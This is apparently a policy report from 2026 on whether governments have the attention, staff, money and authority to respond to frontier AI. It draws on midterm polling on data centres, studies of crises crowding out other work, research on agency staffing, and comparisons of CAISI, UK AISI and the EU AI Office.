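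Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* says that the research firm SSRS planned about 75,000 interviews before election day and 25,000 more at polling places for the main US networks. With a sample that large, sampling error matters less than the wording of the question, which sources paraphrased in different ways. Crowell & Moring and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* both wrote "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) has "AI data centers", which deserves the most weight because CBS was one of the networks SSRS ran the poll for. If CBS's wording is right, voters were rating the importance of data centres, and the 56% can't show how many of them were thinking about advanced AI.

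The format of the question matters too. Voters could call as many things major factors as they liked, and according to CBS News (2026), about nine in ten did so for government corruption and for the cost of living. Questions that make people choose between issues give much lower figures for AI:

| Poll | What people answered | Share naming AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |
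| NBC News, October 2026 | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Punchbowl News, April 2026 | Voters' top three issues, as senior congressional staff saw them | 6% |
| Navigator Research, September 2026 | Policy priorities | 16% |
| Exit poll, November 2026 | Crucial or major factors in their vote | 56% |

*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports the Cygnal poll, in which AI came last among the options. Unlike the other two surveys, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) polled congressional staff, 93% of whom put inflation and the cost of living among voters' top three issues. AI's 16% in the Navigator poll was more than double its figure from the previous December, as Boudreau (2026) reports in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, but still far behind the cost of living and jobs.

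These figures are compatible, because a voter can think data centres matter a good deal and still care more about grocery prices. Britschgi (2026) argues in *It Was a Data Center Election After All* that the two concerns overlap, since the main complaint about data centres is that they raise electricity bills. He also points out that 3% is a lot for an issue that almost nobody would have named in 2024.

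The local votes were much clearer. Voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures related to data centres, and by Mills's account opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them, so Crowell & Moring's statement that voters passed over 40 restrictions is wrong. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, and such measures probably appear mainly where residents are already angry. But in the exit poll, 76% of voters nationally opposed a new data centre in their own community.

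It is harder to say whether this opposition decided any elections. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. Their opposition may not have caused that preference, because people also adopt the positions of candidates they already like. Britschgi cites contrary evidence that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. He suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. About six in ten voters in the exit poll said President Trump was a factor in their vote, which makes it hard to believe an investment strategist's comment to Reuters that the election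 looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

Leading the Future, a political network with about $100 million in initial backing from investors and an OpenAI co-founder, supported candidates from both parties. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that such industry-funded groups struggled to turn spending into victories.

Local harms seem to have driven the backlash more than advanced AI did. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, Talking Points Memo's researchers asked people to explain their view of data centres in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects grew over the year.

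Still, people's views on data centres and on AI are connected. In the exit poll, people who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose a local data centre, and people who expected it to help society were more open to one. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the event Mills covered that wider anxieties about AI shaped how people saw data centres. A town can also vote on a data centre, which it can't do with a frontier model, so people who are worried about AI may vote against a data centre nearby.

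This attention does not necessarily help a government respond to transformative AI, because voters who are angry about water and electricity will reward politicians for dealing with those problems. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permitting and protections for electricity customers, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced three months earlier, had 11 co-sponsors.

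### Capacity or announcements

The main evidence that attention produced capacity is what governments did after ChatGPT's release. Within a year, two governments had bodies for testing frontier models, and in May 2024 Japan, Canada, the European Union and several others pledged to create their own. The US body survived a change of president and the cancellation of earlier AI directives, though it was renamed CAISI, much as Peters and Hogwood's research on organisations would suggest. Some of the new laws also give governments information they previously had no right to, such as SB 53's incident reports and the risk assessments that the EU has required from developers of the most capable models since August 2025.

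Others think governments have mostly made announcements. More countries publish a national AI strategy every year, but Stanford HAI warns that its data on strategies record what governments intend, not how well they carry it out. The UK committed $454 million to AI contracts in 2024, more than a quarter of its total since 2013, but those contracts cover all kinds of AI, so the figure doesn't show how much went to people who oversee it. The official actions that followed the 2026 incidents were mostly inquiries, bills and voluntary promises.

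The first reading is right about 2023, when political attention produced working organisations. The second fits 2026 better so far, but it may be too early to tell. The testing bodies appeared about a year after ChatGPT, and at that pace an agency created in response to the Hugging Face break-in would open around July 2027.

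## What happens to a new problem when other crises compete

A new AI agency takes a year or more to set up, and during that time other crises will compete for the staff, money and political support it needs. Crowding out happens when one issue loses attention, staff or money to another.

When another crisis competes with a new problem, the new problem can lose attention, staff and money. A president who spends a week on a war has less time for everything else. Managers reassign staff to the crisis, often choosing those with the most emergency experience, who may also be the ones preparing for the next emergency. Finance ministries move money to the crisis too. News programmes drop smaller stories to make room for a big one, so politicians hear less about the smaller subjects. A leader can return to an issue the next morning, but a team whose members have moved to other jobs may need months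 to rebuild.

### Why a small extra load causes long delays

An office that is already busy nearly all the time slows down sharply when it gets a little more work. As an invented illustration, take an office that can settle 10 issues a month. Issues arrive at irregular times, and some need more work than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from an issue's arrival to its settlement, in months, is:

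average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a government can handle 10 issues a month and 8 arrive, the average time from arrival to resolution is 1 / (10 − 8), or half a month. If 9.5 arrive, the average is two months, so 19% more work quadruples the average time.

| Issues arriving per month | Capacity in use | Average time per issue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 months |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 months |
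| 9 | 90% | 1 month |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 months |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 months |

An office with spare capacity catches up after a bad week, but one running at 95% of capacity has hardly any quiet weeks to do so. Losing staff has the same effect as gaining work. If 8 issues still arrive each month but the office lends out enough people to cut its capacity from 10 issues a month to 8.5, the average also rises to two months.

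The formula treats all issues alike, but most offices deal with urgent ones first. Suppose that 3 of the 8 issues that arrive each month are urgent, and that staff stop ordinary work whenever an urgent issue comes in. Ordinary issues then take about 0.7 months. If a crisis adds another 1.5 urgent issues a month, urgent issues still take less than a week on average, but ordinary issues now take 3.6 months, about five times as long. Warnings about future AI systems will usually count as ordinary work until something goes wrong.

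Real offices keep a queue from growing indefinitely by hiring people, rushing the work or abandoning some of it, so crowding out may show up as unfinished projects more than as long waits. The figures are also long-run averages, so a crisis lasting only a few weeks would cause less delay than that.

### Disasters that compete with the Olympics

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine shootings. The American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. The US ambassador to India did not declare a disaster, so the storm's victims got no relief from the US government. A similar storm had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered that storm, the ambassador declared a disaster two days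 later, and the victims received relief.

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether competing news reduces US disaster relief. It covers 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The Office of US Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19% of them, and the evening news covered about 10%.

Comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would reveal little about whether coverage increases relief, because worse disasters get more of both, and officials may alert journalists to disasters they already intend to help with. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for events that fill the news but have nothing to do with how much help a disaster's victims need. One was the Olympic Games, held 18 times in the period. They also measured "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical network broadcast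 spent on its first three segments. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson in 1995, news pressure reached sixteen and a half minutes, the highest that year. They averaged news pressure over the 40 days after each disaster and adjusted for the country, the type of disaster, the month and the year.

A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 5 or 6 points less likely to receive relief. Only about 19% of disasters received relief, so the Games reduced the usual chance of relief by more than a quarter. When news pressure was 2.4 minutes higher, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3.

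Eisensee and Strömberg also express the effect in deaths. In their estimates, each extra minute of news pressure lowers the chance of relief by 0.0078, and the chance rises by 0.0442 times the natural logarithm of the number killed. News pressure ranged from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes. To have the same chance of relief at the highest pressure as at the lowest, a disaster therefore needs more deaths by a factor of *x*, where

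0.0442 × ln(*x*) = 0.0078 × (14.19 − 4.42)

This gives an *x* of 5.6, or nearly six times as many deaths. By the same reasoning, a disaster during the Olympics needs about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day.

Competing news has little effect on whether the largest disasters receive relief. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was certain to receive it whatever else was on television, and many small disasters had no chance of it. Across all disasters, news coverage probably raises the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points. For disasters that the networks cover only when little else is happening, the estimate is about 70 points, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true figure could be as low as 20.

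One objection is that big events may reduce relief by distracting officials directly, rather than by displacing news coverage. Several Olympics did create political problems, so the researchers removed the summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, and the effect stayed the same. They also removed the third of observations with the highest news pressure in each year. The four estimates were similar or larger, but with less data, two of them were not statistically significant: the effect of the Olympics on coverage and the effect of news pressure on relief. The study gives good evidence that a shortage of news space changes what governments do. It wasn't designed to measure the effect of leaders having less time, which may matter more in a war.

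An ambassador's declaration is also a small decision. For most of the period it released up to $25,000, though larger sums often followed. Eisensee and Strömberg thought the media might have less influence on domestic policy, because voters see domestic problems for themselves. Voters can see a data centre or a chatbot for themselves, but they depend on the news to learn what happens in an AI company's tests, much as Americans depend on it to learn about a storm in India.

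Contrary to simple crowding out, the study also found that a disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type, on another continent, in the previous three days. A cyberattack might similarly help a warning about AI-written attack software get noticed, even if a war would crowd it out.

### How Brexit planning interrupted pandemic planning

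Shortly before Covid-19 arrived, Britain moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. In October 2016 officials ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of an influenza pandemic, and drew 22 lessons from it. A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had until 2018 to act on them. That year the government also stepped up its no-deal planning, under the name Operation Yellowhammer.

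Preparations for a no-deal Brexit interrupted the UK's pandemic planning, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024), a report on the country's preparedness. In November 2018 an official told the pandemic readiness board that no-deal planning had grown a lot and would keep growing. The chair reminded members that prioritising some areas should not mean deprioritising others. By January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which coordinated emergency planning, had paused everything except no-deal preparations and a few essential activities. According to Reed, in *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, the readiness board didn't meet for a year, and the Department of Health slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 pieces of pandemic planning, including a plan to prepare care homes for a severe flu pandemic.

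Scotland's equivalent board had met every two months but did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019. Officials in Northern Ireland moved to Yellowhammer throughout 2019 and had not returned to pandemic work when Covid arrived. The Welsh board seems to have been waiting for the UK board to update the national flu strategy, so the delay in London held up Welsh officials who had other work to finish. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete for the UK as a whole. In Scotland, 8 of the 22 were incomplete when the pandemic struck.

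Brexit was only partly to blame. The programme was already about two years late, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that it would have missed its deadline anyway. According to an internal email in Northern Ireland, years of underinvestment had left the civil contingencies branch "not fit for purpose". Yellowhammer was unusual only in its size, since the Cabinet Office had moved people between priorities for at least 32 emergencies since 2009. An office that repeatedly lends out its planners will fall behind even if no single emergency is very large.

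Preparing for Brexit also helped the country respond to Covid. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that it had made the country "match fit" because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, and Michael Gove agreed. According to other evidence, officials had also come to understand essential supply chains better and had built up stocks of critical medicines. Dowden and Gove were defending the record of a government they had served in, but the value of the medicine stocks doesn't depend on their account.

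The flu plans were arguably less useful than they seemed, because ministers virtually abandoned the national flu strategy once Covid arrived. A plan for the wrong disease may not help, unlike a larger stockpile or workforce, which can be useful in many emergencies. But the inquiry thought Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its past exercises. Some of the unfinished work, such as expanding social care capacity, would have helped in any pandemic. Nobody can say how many of the 14 lessons officials would have completed without Yellowhammer.

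### Whether people stop worrying

Voters might make crowding out worse if they stopped caring about one danger whenever another appeared. Psychologists call this idea the "finite pool of worry". Some research supported it after the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change fell, and Covid provided a larger test.

For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became slightly more likely to agree that climate change was real. Asked during a strict lockdown which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% said climate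 change and 33% said Covid.

People talked about climate change much less during the Covid pandemic. Its share of British tweets fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed billions of Facebook posts and found that Americans shared 80% less climate content that spring, though sharing recovered briefly during the autumn wildfires. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

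These two survey studies are more convincing because their results went against earlier work by some of the researchers. Lorraine Whitmarsh and Elke Weber, who each worked on one of the studies, had both found that climate concern fell after the recession, and Weber had developed the hypothesis. But Evensen and colleagues admit that climate protests and new climate policies between their two surveys may have offset any effect of Covid.

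Studies of Twitter give some support to the original idea. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* interprets its results as consistent with that idea, and *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when Covid surged. This effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. Tweets show what people chose to write about that day, while survey respondents answer questions about a subject they may not have thought of for weeks, so the Twitter and survey results can both be true.

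The distinction between attention and concern matters less if people who stop paying attention to a problem eventually worry less about it. CU Boulder (2020) describes a study in which briefly directing people's attention to an environmental risk made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. If the reverse also holds, a problem that stays out of the news for years might come to seem less serious. A war may also affect concern differently than a pandemic does. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence on the finite pool of worry mixed and cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

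Climate change was also a familiar danger by 2020, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a permanent worry for many people. In Navigator Research's 2026 polling, AI rose as a policy priority over a period that included a war, even though AI is a newer problem and concern about it might have been more fragile.

### AI policy during the Iran war

The United States and Iran went to war around the end of February 2026. They agreed a shaky ceasefire in early April, but a stalemate in the Strait of Hormuz continued to disrupt shipping and raise American petrol prices (CBS News, 2026, *House Republicans pull vote on Iran war resolution*). On 1 May President Trump told Congress in a letter that hostilities had "terminated", but he also made clear in the letter that the war might be far from over (PBS News, 2026, *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*).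 By 10 June the two countries were exchanging strikes again (Caldwell, 2026, *Iran Fighting Intensifies With Congress Divided on War Power Questions*). The US government was also dealing with a trade war and approaching the midterm elections.

No study appears to have tested whether competing crises slowed official action on AI. The available evidence consists of news reports, which mostly point to other causes.

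The White House kept working on AI during the fighting. In March, in the first weeks of the war, it published a plan for the first comprehensive federal AI law and pressed Congress to pass it that year. Dastin's *La Maison Blanche souhaite que la première grande loi fédérale sur l'IA* describes officials promoting the plan at a Washington forum in the same month that drones hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The two subjects did not always compete, because the US military was using AI to find targets in the war.

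The clearest delay came in late May, when Trump postponed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models just before he was due to sign it, with guests already invited. *트럼프, AI 행정명령 유보·이란 공습 준비…연휴 일정 취소하고 백악관 복귀* (정), a Korean news report drawing on the *Wall Street Journal* and CBS, attributes the postponement to a warning from Trump's adviser David Sacks that the reviews could slow American companies and help China. Trump himself said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. These explanations point to objections to the policy rather than crowding out by another crisis, although that same weekend Trump also cancelled his holiday plans, including attending his son's wedding, while the military prepared for possible new strikes on Iran.

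The war could still have affected the outcome. Most of the White House staff who wanted the reviews worked on national security, and security officials were busy preparing for strikes that week. They may have had less time to argue back, though none of the reports mentions this. In any case, the delay was short. Trump signed an order on 2 June, and on 3 June the House voted to halt the military action against Iran (WTOP News, *House approves war powers resolution to halt military action against Iran*, 2026).

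Congress was slower. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June 2026 that an AI law was unlikely that year. Congress had only several weeks of legislating left before the midterms, many Democrats preferred to wait until after them, and members of both parties distrusted the industry. When a reporter asked Senator Maria Cantwell whether Congress could pass something that year, she answered, "It's June." CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that in September some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

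None of those explanations includes the war with Iran, but it did take up some of Congress's limited time. By 21 May the Senate had voted at least eight times on whether to advance measures about the war. Asharq Al-Awsat's *مجلس الشيوخ يعرقل مشروعاً لتقييد صلاحيات ترمب في حرب إيران* reports that in July the House passed a budget framework of $95 billion, of which $73 billion was for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, mostly for operations against Iran. There is no sign that Congress took any of this money from AI work. A vote takes little time, but leaders may have spent more time finding votes and negotiating, which no published record measures.

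The war probably had a small effect on the timing of AI policy compared with the dispute over China and the election calendar. This judgement rests on only a few news reports, which describe the reasons people gave for delays and can easily miss meetings that never took place. A proper test would need an event that takes up officials' time but has no other connection to AI, such as the Olympics. It would also need to measure decisions that are made often, such as when agencies publish guidance or answer letters from Congress, because presidents sign too few AI orders for statistical analysis.

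### Work that continues through a crisis

Specialised agencies can work in parallel, so a war does not have to stop work on AI. UK AISI published its estimate of how fast AI's cyber capabilities were growing in May 2026, while much of the American government was occupied with Iran. Testing a model requires engineers and computers, but the head of government doesn't have to be involved. Such work tends to stall when it needs a decision from senior leaders, or when the specialists are diverted to a crisis, as they were in Britain in 2019.

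Crises can also leave a government with more capacity than it had before. Britain set up the Health Security Agency in 2021, during the pandemic, and the extra civil servants it had already hired for Brexit were available to help run the Covid response. Peters and Hogwood found that organisations created in a crisis often last. But new staff are useful for a later problem only if they have the right skills, and few of those hired for Brexit could have tested a frontier AI model.

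The effect of a crisis on AI work depends partly on which specialists the crisis requires. A war over shipping lanes mostly requires diplomats and naval planners, but a large cyberattack would require many of the people who test AI models for hacking ability. Governments would therefore be most tempted to borrow their AI testers when the tests mattered most.

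## Staff, money and authority in civilian agencies

An agency with a thousand engineers can lend fifty of them to an emergency and carry on with its other work. Government bodies for frontier AI are much smaller, and one of them, CAISI, struggled to keep a director in 2026. Research on other agencies gives some idea of how much staffing matters. Economists and political scientists have measured how understaffing slows an office down, how much depends on individual officials, and how often governments act on evidence their own staff helped to produce.

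### Understaffing and delay

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office in the White House, reviews most major US regulations before they take effect. People often see it as the president's instrument for controlling the agencies that draft them. In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) used data on more than 22,000 regulations and found that both politics and OIRA's workload affected its reviews. Reviews took longer when OIRA had too few staff and too much work, and low capacity also made it harder for the president to speed up the rules he most wanted.

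The result about priority rules is more worrying for AI. In a simple queue, an office that always handles urgent work first can get much busier before the urgent work suffers. Priority status protected rules at OIRA less than this, probably because somebody still has to read and analyse a priority rule, and an overworked office has nobody free to do it. A president who declares AI a priority may therefore get less out of an understaffed agency than he expects.

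The average OIRA review took 50 days between 1994 and 2011 and 79 days in 2012, according to ACUS (2013), a statement by a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Roll Call's *More Resources for Regulatory Review Would Benefit Consumers* (2013), a commentary arguing for a larger staff, reports that OIRA had shrunk from 90 employees to 45 since its creation in 1981, while federal regulatory agencies had added about 75,000 employees, or 51%. Staffing probably wasn't the only cause of the jump in 2012, because it was a presidential election year and a White House may prefer to delay controversial rules in such a year.

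Bolton and his co-authors used historical records rather than an experiment, so OIRA may have been busiest when the rules were also unusually hard. Slow reviews can also be careful. Roll Call cites research by Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall, who found that rules with longer reviews had more thorough analysis. If that is right, an understaffed office that hurries will do worse work. Shapiro and Morrall estimated that hiring more reviewers was the most cost-effective way to get careful reviews.

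### How much depends on individual officials

The number of employees is a poor measure of how good an agency is. Bednar (2025), in the *Stanford Law Review*, reports that policymaking capacity varies more across US federal agencies than people often assume. Officials with the same job can also differ greatly in how well they do it, and the best measurement of this comes from Russia.

Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, studied 16 million public purchases made in Russia between 2011 and 2016. They chose procurement because an official who buys ordinary goods has one clear aim, to pay as little as the rules allow. Russian procurement officers find their own jobs, because no central agency recruits them and assigns them to posts. As a result, many officials have worked with several organisations, and many organisations with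 several officials.

If a hospital pays less for printer paper than a school does, the reason might be the hospital, the official who buys for it, or a cheaper kind of paper. To deal with differences in the goods, the researchers used the text of contracts to sort purchases into narrow categories. They then treated each price roughly as a sum:

price (in logarithms) = type of good + organisation + official + everything else

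Suppose two officials have each bought paper for both a hospital and a school. If both institutions pay 10% less when the first official buys, the method attributes that 10% to the official. It attributes the difference to the hospital if the hospital pays less than the school whichever official buys.

Officials and organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices, with each accounting for about half of that share. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as those at the 75th percentile, Russia would have spent about 12% less on procurement, saving around $10 billion a year, or roughly 15% of what the Russian state spends on health care. Buyers who paid low prices also tended to have fewer problems such as delays and cost overruns, so they don't seem to have saved money by accepting worse work.

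The causal claim is fairly convincing, because prices fell sharply when an organisation switched to a better official and rose when it switched to a worse one. Results were similar for medicines, which are much the same whoever buys them, so hidden differences in quality are less likely to explain the pattern. Effective buyers set lower maximum prices, and they attracted and admitted more bidders. Measures of corruption did not predict which buyers were effective.

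Best and colleagues also found that a policy's effect depends on who carries it out. Russia favoured domestic manufacturers by paying winning bidders who offered foreign goods only 85% of their bid. Under this rule, prices fell by 12% for the least effective quarter of buyers and by 0.7% for the most effective quarter, and some of the very best buyers paid more. Less effective buyers benefited more because they had few bidders to start with, so the local firms that the rule encouraged to bid made a bigger difference to competition.

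A government that copies another country's AI law may therefore get different results from it. The study doesn't show how different, because it looked at purchases of ordinary goods, where price makes officials' performance unusually easy to measure. There is no equivalent measure of how well an official has tested a frontier model. Individual skill could matter even more in that kind of work, but nobody has measured it this way.

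### Why cities ignored their own trials

Good staff are of limited use if nobody acts on what they find. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that uses psychology to improve public services. Most trials compared two versions of a letter or email, such as a request to pay a traffic fine, to see which got more people to respond. The new versions raised the response rate by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 15%.

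Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, asked every city department involved whether it still used the new version. Conditions for adoption were nearly ideal, since the changes were cheap, the departments had helped design them, and the evidence came from each city's own residents. Even so, cities had adopted only 27% of the new versions.

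| Circumstance | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The new version did worse in the trial | 25% |
| It did better, but not by a statistically significant margin | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
| The city's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
| The contact still worked there | 33% |
| The city had not sent such a letter before the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |
| The city already sent such a letter | 67% (14 of 21) |

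The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 38% of the new versions with the largest effects and 17% of those with the smallest, but with so few trials that gap could be chance. Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending a similar letter. If it had, someone was already responsible for sending it, and adopting the result meant changing the wording. If the letter was new, the city needed a new routine for sending it, and when it adopted nothing, it had stopped sending letters.

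The gap of 55 percentage points between new and existing letters was much larger than the 11 that researchers and staff of such teams had predicted. With all the study's controls it grew to 60 points, with a standard error of 15, so the true figure is probably between 30 and 90. The gap also appeared in comparisons of trials within the same city, so it isn't explained by well-run cities having more existing letters, though some other difference between the two kinds of trial could still contribute. Cities got only about a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting everything that worked.

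DellaVigna and colleagues then asked city employees what would help them to adopt successful changes. The employees said that priority from decision-makers would help more than funding, staff or training, and that stronger evidence and reminders would help least. Their answers may differ from what would work, but they fit the pattern of adoption.

Changing a letter is far easier than acting on a test of a frontier model, so these percentages don't transfer to AI, but the point about routines probably does. Officials are more likely to act on a test result if it feeds into a decision they already have to make, such as whether a department may buy the software. A report that no official has to act on is more likely to be set aside, like the letters that cities sent once and dropped.

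### Three AI bodies

Governments gave their AI bodies very different levels of authority. CAISI and UK AISI are testing organisations with no power over companies, while the EU AI Office is a regulator.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Tests models and helps to write standards | Tests models and advises government | Enforces rules for general-purpose models |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's | 125 in late 2025, for all its work |
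| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Legal right to demand information |
| Who has to act on its findings | Nobody | Nobody | Developers that sell in the EU |

### CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026), a NIST web page, describes the institute's work on AI as research, testing, guidelines and standards, none of which involves enforcement. As of July 2026, no statute defined CAISI's duties, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Those duties include managing voluntary agreements with AI companies, testing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other agencies' work on AI risks.

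Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also had a $10 million loan to spend over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. That gave it about $15 million in 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to double the appropriation, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year.

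Published comparisons with UK AISI differ because they count different funds. Transformer includes the loan and says UK AISI has almost six times as much money. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) counts only the appropriation, which it puts at about one-eighth of the UK budget.

| Source | CAISI's yearly funding | UK AISI's budget, as a multiple | Implied UK budget |
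|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | About $15 million | Almost 6 | Almost $90 million |
| Associated Press | $10 million | About 8 | About $80 million |

The implied UK budgets are close enough that rounding or exchange rates could explain the remaining difference. The first comparison is better for 2026, because CAISI had the loan to spend, but the second is a better guide to what happens after the loan runs out, unless Congress appropriates more.

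CAISI had an unstable year. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and he was reportedly removed partly because of the administration's hostility to the company. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

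It is reasonable to keep some test results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But UK AISI tests for the same abilities and still published its estimate of how fast they were growing. After a complete halt to publication, outsiders can no longer judge how good CAISI's work is, and the public has to rely more on what the companies publish about themselves.

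By early November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited by the Associated Press, who did not want to be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

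The little evidence there is suggests that CAISI still had a minor role. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's most capable models days before the Commerce Department itself imposed export controls on them in 2026, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the four leaders of the new White House task force, none of whom is from the Commerce Department. They come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office.

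### UK AISI

UK AISI has no regulatory powers, and it depends on companies to let it test their models. It has more money, staff and computing power than CAISI, and better connections. Its priority access to Britain's national supercomputers matters because testing a frontier model thoroughly takes a lot of computing power.

UK AISI's connections to the rest of government run through particular people and partner agencies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that intercepts communications, as the institute's interim director. UK AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend themselves against hacking, so a finding about a model's hacking ability can reach people who already respond to such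 threats. However, influence that depends on one adviser could disappear when she changes jobs or a new prime minister replaces her.

The safety reports that companies publish with their models give some evidence of the difference. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. The companies decide what goes into these reports, and CAISI may have passed on discoveries privately. But the pattern is the same across several reports from two companies, and UK AISI would be expected to find more because it has more than three times CAISI's staff.

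### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has legal powers that neither testing body has. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include extra duties for developers of the most capable ones. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to fix a problem, impose fines, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

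Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the EU's AI Office has the staff to use these powers well. The office had 125 employees in late 2025, close to its goal of 140. They work across six units, including one for robotics and one for socially useful AI, and only two of the six handle the relevant rules. An even split would give those two about 42 people between them. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI developers proposed 100 people for the safety unit alone, and 200 for carrying out the AI Act as a whole. By comparison, METR has 30 staff and concentrates almost entirely on the risks from AI agents, which are only part of what the AI Office oversees.

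The AI Office has been slow to hire because it has to follow the European Commission's employment rules. Its managers also face pressure to balance nationalities, and the office has had trouble filling even leadership posts. The 27 member states are building their own AI authorities and recruiting from the same pool of candidates. Germany's draft law alone proposed 100 posts. A recent amendment to the AI Act also added to the office's work by making it responsible for AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

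The office can punish a failure to report much more easily than it can check whether a report is true. Developers have to notify it when they expect a model in training to become powerful enough for the extra duties. Companies that follow the code of practice also have to submit a report on each such model's tests and safeguards by the time they release it. Lawyers can establish that a company missed a deadline or ignored a request, and the office can fine it for that. Checking a report's accuracy takes engineers and a great deal of computing, and Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for where the computing would come from. Without both, the office would depend on developers' own assessments, as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

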